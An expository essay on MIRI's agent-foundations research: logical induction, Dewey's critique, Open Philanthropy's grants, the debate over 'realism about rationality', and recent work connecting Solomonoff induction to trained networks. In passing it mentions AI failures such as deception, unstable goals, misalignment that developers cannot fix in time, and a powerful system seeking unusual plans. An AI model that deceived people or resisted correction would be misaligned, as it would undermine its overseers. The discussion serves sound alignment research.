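Soares had a more specific complaint about the reviews of the two weakest papers. He agreed that neither was "particularly compelling on its own", and had thought of them as a single result. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations and *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from frequencies, and MIRI had discovered that the simplest method for doing either interferes with doing the other. The external reviewers could not give much credit for this because they assessed each paper separately. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* noticed the conflict and thought it might be the more interesting part, but was "still not super optimistic".

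### Logical induction

The conflict led MIRI to the fifth item, a result called logical induction. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work but had not yet written it up, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

*Logical Induction*, which MIRI released that September, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 30% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another, which settles some of the bets.

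The traders are computer programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows at most polynomially with the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss on unsettled bets counts as possible if it would result from some combination of outcomes that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

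This one condition produces both abilities that MIRI had struggled to combine. Suppose two sentences can't both be true, but their prices add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making mistakes like this, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the prices must eventually fit the logical relation. Now suppose the reasoner keeps charging 15 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7" on later and later digits. A trader who sells these shares will have to pay $1 about one time in ten, and so will gain about 5 cents a share on average. The trader can keep its possible losses bounded by limiting how much it has at stake at any moment. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

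The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the condition. It combines the efficient traders into one firm and gives each a budget. Every day it searches by brute force for prices at which the firm's trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough each day that the total gain stays bounded.

Logical induction is a much better result than either of the papers it grew out of, and it answers the complaint that MIRI's definitions were arbitrary, because so many desirable properties follow from one condition. It does not answer the objection about fixed systems, because someone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and his co-authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

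### Dewey's case against HRAD

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts about HRAD. He had often found MIRI's reasons for the research hard to pin down, so he set out a simple case for it that he had worded with Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director. The case is that advanced AI will have enormous effects, and that many possible systems will reach a point after which people can't intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one is likely to be catastrophic, so people should work out the description first.

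Dewey accepted much of this, including MIRI's criticisms of AIXI. But he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of some part of reasoning had helped anyone explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest things to finished HRAD. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but he considered that a much weaker kind of help. He would have expected some early HRAD results to apply to existing systems if HRAD were going to apply to advanced ones.

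Dewey also thought that good basic science should have won over more AI researchers. He didn't think poor communication was enough to explain the lack of support, because other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction, had attracted prominent supporters. He gave a counterexample himself, MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy even though it had few advocates among philosophers. But philosophers who had seriously evaluated that work had persuaded him of its value, and he had no comparable evidence for HRAD.

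Dewey thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through steps that people endorse. It could also check with people when it met something unfamiliar. It wouldn't need to understand human wishes perfectly, since even with a crude understanding it would know that people don't want it to kill them. Dewey admitted that very little work had been done on whether this would hold for systems much more capable than people.

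He put the chance that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20% if they did little other alignment research, and at around 10% allowing for other research. These were rough judgements, which he did not calculate from his separate doubts. He was keen to support some HRAD even at 10%, because other funders were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

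Soares called Dewey's version a decent summary, but he didn't think that a minor mistake would usually end in catastrophe. He expected that a flawed project's AI wouldn't work, or that its developers would see it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time. He worried about small choices made early that are very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers in the early 1970s chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. A program that mishandles the marker can run on into memory it should not touch, and attackers were still exploiting such errors decades later. The example shows how much harm an early choice can eventually cause, but it is weaker evidence that deeper theory would have prevented the mistake, because storing the length was already a known alternative.

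Soares answered Dewey's point about precedents by saying that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to cite Thomas Bayes and Judea Pearl, whose theories of probability and causation help researchers choose the right tools and see whether they are making progress. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. These examples show that basic theory can help people build AI, but none is the kind of case Dewey was looking for, in which a full description of ideal reasoning fixed a particular system.

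Dewey also asked which failures HRAD would prevent. Soares replied that there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once, including deception and unstable goals. That may be true of basic science in general, but it leaves a funder with few ways to find out whether this research is working.

### The later grants

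Dewey had written that he wasn't sure how many strong advocates among AI researchers it would take to change his mind. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, largely because one outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

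This partly supports Soares's complaint about the review, since a well-qualified outsider admired the combined result. But that was only one reviewer, and admiration for the mathematics doesn't show that it will make AI safer.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. It wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little by the 2020 grant, and that it had based the amount on the combined judgments of a committee. So the larger sums are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more convinced of HRAD's value. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest to date and expected it, together with the rest of the 2019 money, to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years.

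The four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The $10 million gift that MIRI announced in 2026 came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient Giving's longtime partner.

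## Could a theory of ideal reasoning tell us anything about trained neural networks?

Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a full description of ideal reasoning to fix a real AI system. This may be because the theory was young. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested a deeper reason, that intelligence may not have an exact theory. He called the opposite view "realism about rationality".

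### Momentum and fitness

A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to turn out like momentum, which is simply mass times velocity and which physicists can prove things about. Ngo expected it to turn out more like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can take an organism's traits and write down a simple equation for its fitness, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

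Ngo listed some beliefs that seem natural to a realist. One is that a simple but powerful theory describes intelligence in general. (He didn't count AIXI, for the same reason he didn't count physics as a simple theory of biology.) Others are that there is an ideal decision theory, that AGI will very likely be an "agent", and that a given body of evidence justifies one objective degree of confidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo didn't claim that all of these are false, and he was mainly explaining his position rather than defending it. But he pointed out that human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that anyone had built.

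The essay grew out of a conversation in which Ngo said that people can live with some contradictions among their moral preferences. A friend answered that this was like accepting "51 is prime" as an axiom, and that the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he were scaled up to a far larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might still be a patchwork, and that there may be no single correct way to scale a person up.

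By 2020 Ngo thought he had put the issue badly. He had meant to ask how much we can learn about the AI we are worried about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. Einstein learned a great deal from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but Ngo wasn't sure that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live for arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many children, and he didn't think "perfect fitness" made sense. If perfect rationality doesn't make sense either, studying it is a poor way to learn about real minds, even if real minds follow laws.

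### Can messy things have a clean theory?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought Ngo was wrong about fitness. She argued that it is well defined as the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. No simple equation can describe a particular species because each species is a rather arbitrary result of a general process. Similarly, brains could be full of accidental detail while intelligence has a fairly simple abstract theory.

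Kosoy also pointed out that part of such a theory already exists. In computational learning theory, researchers prove, under stated assumptions, how well an algorithm will do on new cases after seeing a certain number of examples. Some deep-learning methods adapt algorithms, such as Q-learning, that have proofs of this kind. Ngo accepted this as evidence for realism, but as far as he knew the theory had not played an important part in deep learning's success. He worried that an abstract theory of intelligence would produce only conclusions such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which don't help make an AI safe.

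Ngo's essay changed the mind of one commenter who had initially agreed with Kosoy. Their example was multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. A more complicated method takes about *n*^2.8, and one that takes about *n*^2.4 is far more complicated. "Algorithms don't get simpler as they get better," the commenter concluded. Kosoy answered that a simple method is available to anyone who wants reasonable efficiency and doesn't insist on the best exponent. That is true, but companies competing to build the most capable AI want the most efficient methods.

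Abram Demski, then at MIRI, didn't think Ngo's description fit him. "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world," he wrote in 2018. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency and decision-making, and making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were that confused. In 2020 he added that his view was closer to "rationality is like fitness". Biologists don't much care how exact the concept of fitness is, but they still badly needed the theory of evolution.

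Demski also objected to the idea that MIRI studied perfect reasoners. Logical uncertainty concerns reasoners with limited computing power, and logical induction describes how such a reasoner improves. In his account, MIRI inherited perfect rationality from older theories of probability and decision, and was trying to make it more realistic. Ngo replied that this won't get far if the starting point is incoherent. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory began with gambling games and is now useful almost everywhere. But he conceded that logical induction still needs a massive amount of computing power, so it is still far from describing a neural network.

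### How many layers can an inexact theory support?

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, turned the dispute into a question about engineering. His argument starts from the fact that people build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code that computes it. Someone who had to explain a search engine purely in terms of logic gates would fail.

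This works only because each layer is extremely reliable. If each of ten layers did what the next one needed 90% of the time, and failures were independent, the whole stack would work only about 35% of the time.

Shah agreed that inexact theories are useful, but he thought people could usually build only one layer on top of them. For example, a rough grasp of evolution is enough to conclude that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, because the conclusion is directly about evolution. As Shah understood it, MIRI's plan had more layers. MIRI would develop a theory, the theory would change how researchers do machine learning, and that change would lead to a safe AGI. He thought a theory would have to be very exact to support that many layers, and he doubted that any theory of rationality would be. He had only "weak confidence" in all of this.

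One commenter replied that engineers can build reliable things from unreliable parts if they know how unreliable the parts are. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, for example, because its designers allowed for failures. Shah agreed that error bars would help, but he would be surprised if a mathematical theory of real-world rationality had ones narrow enough to be useful, since theories of why deep learning works on new data mostly didn't.

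Shah had earlier attributed three claims to MIRI, and to Demski in particular:

1. People can learn more than they already know about how ideal agents reason.
2. This will let people build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
3. It will happen in time to affect real AI systems.

Demski more or less accepted the first two claims but was pessimistic about the third. He worked as if it were true anyway, because he was even more pessimistic about what would happen if it were false. Shah accepted the first claim and some of the second. So neither of them expected the theory to arrive in time, and much of their disagreement was about how bad the alternatives were. They also agreed that it mattered whether a theory of rationality could be exact enough to build on in layers, and Shah guessed that it couldn't.

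Demski also replied with an analogy from computer security, where an expert doesn't need an exact model of every attacker, only an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that nobody can be confident in them if the theory is inexact and the system is one or more layers above it.

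David Manheim thought Shah's test was the wrong one. Adding layers to a theory always loses some accuracy, even in physics, but physicists can move from quantum theory to Newton's laws because they know how much accuracy they lose. Manheim argued that economists are often better off with the assumption that people are perfectly rational, which they know is false, than with more realistic psychology, because they can at least begin to measure how wrong the simple assumption is. This improves on Shah's argument, and it means that MIRI could use an inexact theory only if it knew how large the errors were.

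Shah saw value in some theoretical work. In June 2020 he praised work that clears up confusions about AI itself, such as the idea that people could "just unplug" a dangerous system. He was also more hopeful about Kosoy's plan to prove that some impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue that a practical one resembles it. That plan is about the AI that people would eventually build, whereas he thought HRAD was at least one step further removed from it.

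### Four cases for HRAD

By then it was hard to tell what the two sides disagreed about. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), Issa Rice tried to sort out the arguments. Rice and Manheim developed the result into four cases for the research in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022).

| Case | What HRAD would have to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
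| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for safety | It might also speed up the building of dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | A clearer grasp of reasoning, which need not be exact | Other research does this too, and inexact ideas may be too far from real AI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one AI that its makers understand | There may be no such theory, or it may be too costly to use |
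| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly what any AI will do, however people built it | There may be no theory that covers every design |

Of these, only prediction would let a theorist work out what a neural network trained by someone else will do. It is also the most ambitious, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it, although some critics seemed to assume it was MIRI's aim. Kosoy thought it was too much to ask, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. The researcher John Wentworth disagreed. He was working towards such a theory and expected to find one.

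Rice combined the cases into a formula for when HRAD should be the top priority in technical alignment research:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

- A: Research on making machine-learning systems safe is not promising.
- B: Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI.
- C: People can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: People can use a precise theory to help align AGI.
- E: People can find a precise theory that predicts what arbitrary agents will do.

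Shah uses "precise" to mean exact enough to support at least two further layers. Suppose that A and C are true and B and D are false. Then "C and D" is false, so the conclusion depends on E. If E is also false, nothing inside the brackets is true, and HRAD is not the top priority. MIRI would have been right that machine-learning safety is unpromising and that there is a precise theory of rationality, but it would still have picked the wrong research. If A and B are both true, HRAD is the top priority regardless of the other claims.

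The critics disputed different claims. MIRI accepted A, but Christiano denied it because he thought work on existing methods was promising. Shah denied B, at least for theories as far removed from AI as MIRI's, and he also denied C. Rice thought Christiano seemed to deny C too, because Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be "messy". Dewey's doubts were mostly about D. He suspected that a full description of ideal reasoning would be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

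Ngo's position doesn't fit the formula. He told Rice that he was very excited about deconfusion and about imprecise theories of intelligence, which sounds like accepting B. But he didn't expect precise technical research to lead to them, and he wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. The formula also treats each letter as either true or false, while most of these people were reasoning in probabilities, as Dewey was with his 10%. Rice and Manheim reported wide agreement that several approaches are worth pursuing at once. That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that HRAD should come first.

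### Ngo changes his mind

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair tried to explain why researchers in the field rarely run experiments. They study agents, which are real, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical. One reader objected at length that mathematics without experiments usually ends up describing nothing, and quoted one of Ngo's 2018 replies in support.

Ngo then wrote in the comments, in about September or October 2025, that his position had changed "dramatically". He now endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to see how close. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. But in the reply that the reader had quoted, Ngo had used sociologists studying happiness to show where the physicist's approach goes wrong, because they might spend years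 on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

Ngo has also written that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. That is a reason to look for general laws, but it doesn't address his earlier point that neural networks are messy. He also did not come to accept all of MIRI's picture. He endorsed another commenter's description of a broad field that includes Turing's work on computation and Darwin's on evolution, and that commenter did not expect the field to end in one final theory.

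Altair told his critics he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work he didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more years.

### From ideal predictors to real ones

Other researchers have started to connect idealized theory with trained networks. They most often use Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method behind AIXI. Solomonoff induction predates MIRI, but much of MIRI's early work started from it.

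Training connects ideal reasoning to neural networks. Suppose a network learns to predict sequences that come from many sources, some more common than others. If training worked perfectly, the network would behave as if it assigned each source a probability, updated those probabilities as it read, and used them to average the sources' predictions. If the sources were all possible programs, with shorter ones more common, the network would be doing Solomonoff induction.

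Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a limited version of this in 2024 by training several kinds of network on the output of random programs. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, did best, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), although they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, had predicted that ordinary language models would be reasonably good at this kind of task without special training. He wrote in the comments on Altair's post that they apparently are, but called the evidence "very loose".

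In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that the explanation for why neural networks do well on new problems must include something like Solomonoff induction. They start from the point that data alone never determine the next case. For example, if a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers. A learner can do better than chance only if it starts out favouring some functions over others. That preference can't originally come from experience, because learning from experience already requires one. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for whatever a short program can produce from the information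 the learner already has.

There is some evidence that networks have a bias like this before training. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in wide networks, an unusually large share of possible parameter settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A setting picked at random from those that fit the data will therefore tend to produce a simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this extends to short programs in general, or what it means for how people train networks in practice.

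*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that much of what looks like the network's own good judgement comes from people's choice of training data. In the experiment with random programs, for instance, the researchers supplied the program-like structure themselves. But as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, a network could fit all of its training data and still produce any output at all on new inputs, so if it does well on them, the network or the way it learns must be partly responsible.

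*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google, also uses MIRI's ideas. It extends AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict, using reflective oracles, a mathematical device that MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and others published in 2015. Reflective oracles let idealized agents reason about worlds that contain other agents like themselves. The resulting agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues suggest this as a model of AI agents built on language models, which also predict both actions and observations. However, their results are theorems about ideal agents, and researchers still need to find out whether trained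 agents behave this way.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) comes closest to providing what Manheim asked for, an error of known size. It calculates how badly a predictor can do if it is nearly as good as the ideal. Let η be the gap between the predictor's average loss and the ideal's, and let *w* be the weight of an environment, which is roughly how common it is in training. The extra error is at most about η averaged over all environments, but it can be as large as about η/*w* in a single one. If η is 0.01 and *w* is one in a million, the extra error is at most about 0.01 on average but can reach about 10,000 in the rare environment.

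For example, suppose a string of symbols begins only one sequence in a million. A predictor could guess blindly for the 10,000 steps after that string and match the ideal everywhere else. Its average loss would rise by no more than 0.01, because the string is so rare. But in a world that always starts with the string, the predictor would guess blindly 10,000 times in a row.

Mathematicians would call this bound tight, because nobody can improve it by more than a constant factor. Shah wanted a bound narrow enough to be useful, and this one is too loose for that in rare situations. Rare situations matter most for safety if Yudkowsky was right that a powerful system's search for unusual plans will lead it into unusual situations. So we can learn something about trained networks from idealized theory here, mostly that a good average score guarantees very little in rare cases.

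Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the average extra error is at most about *C*η plus a small term that grows with the logarithm of *C*. Developers can therefore partly remedy the problem by adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data, provided they know in advance which tasks those are.
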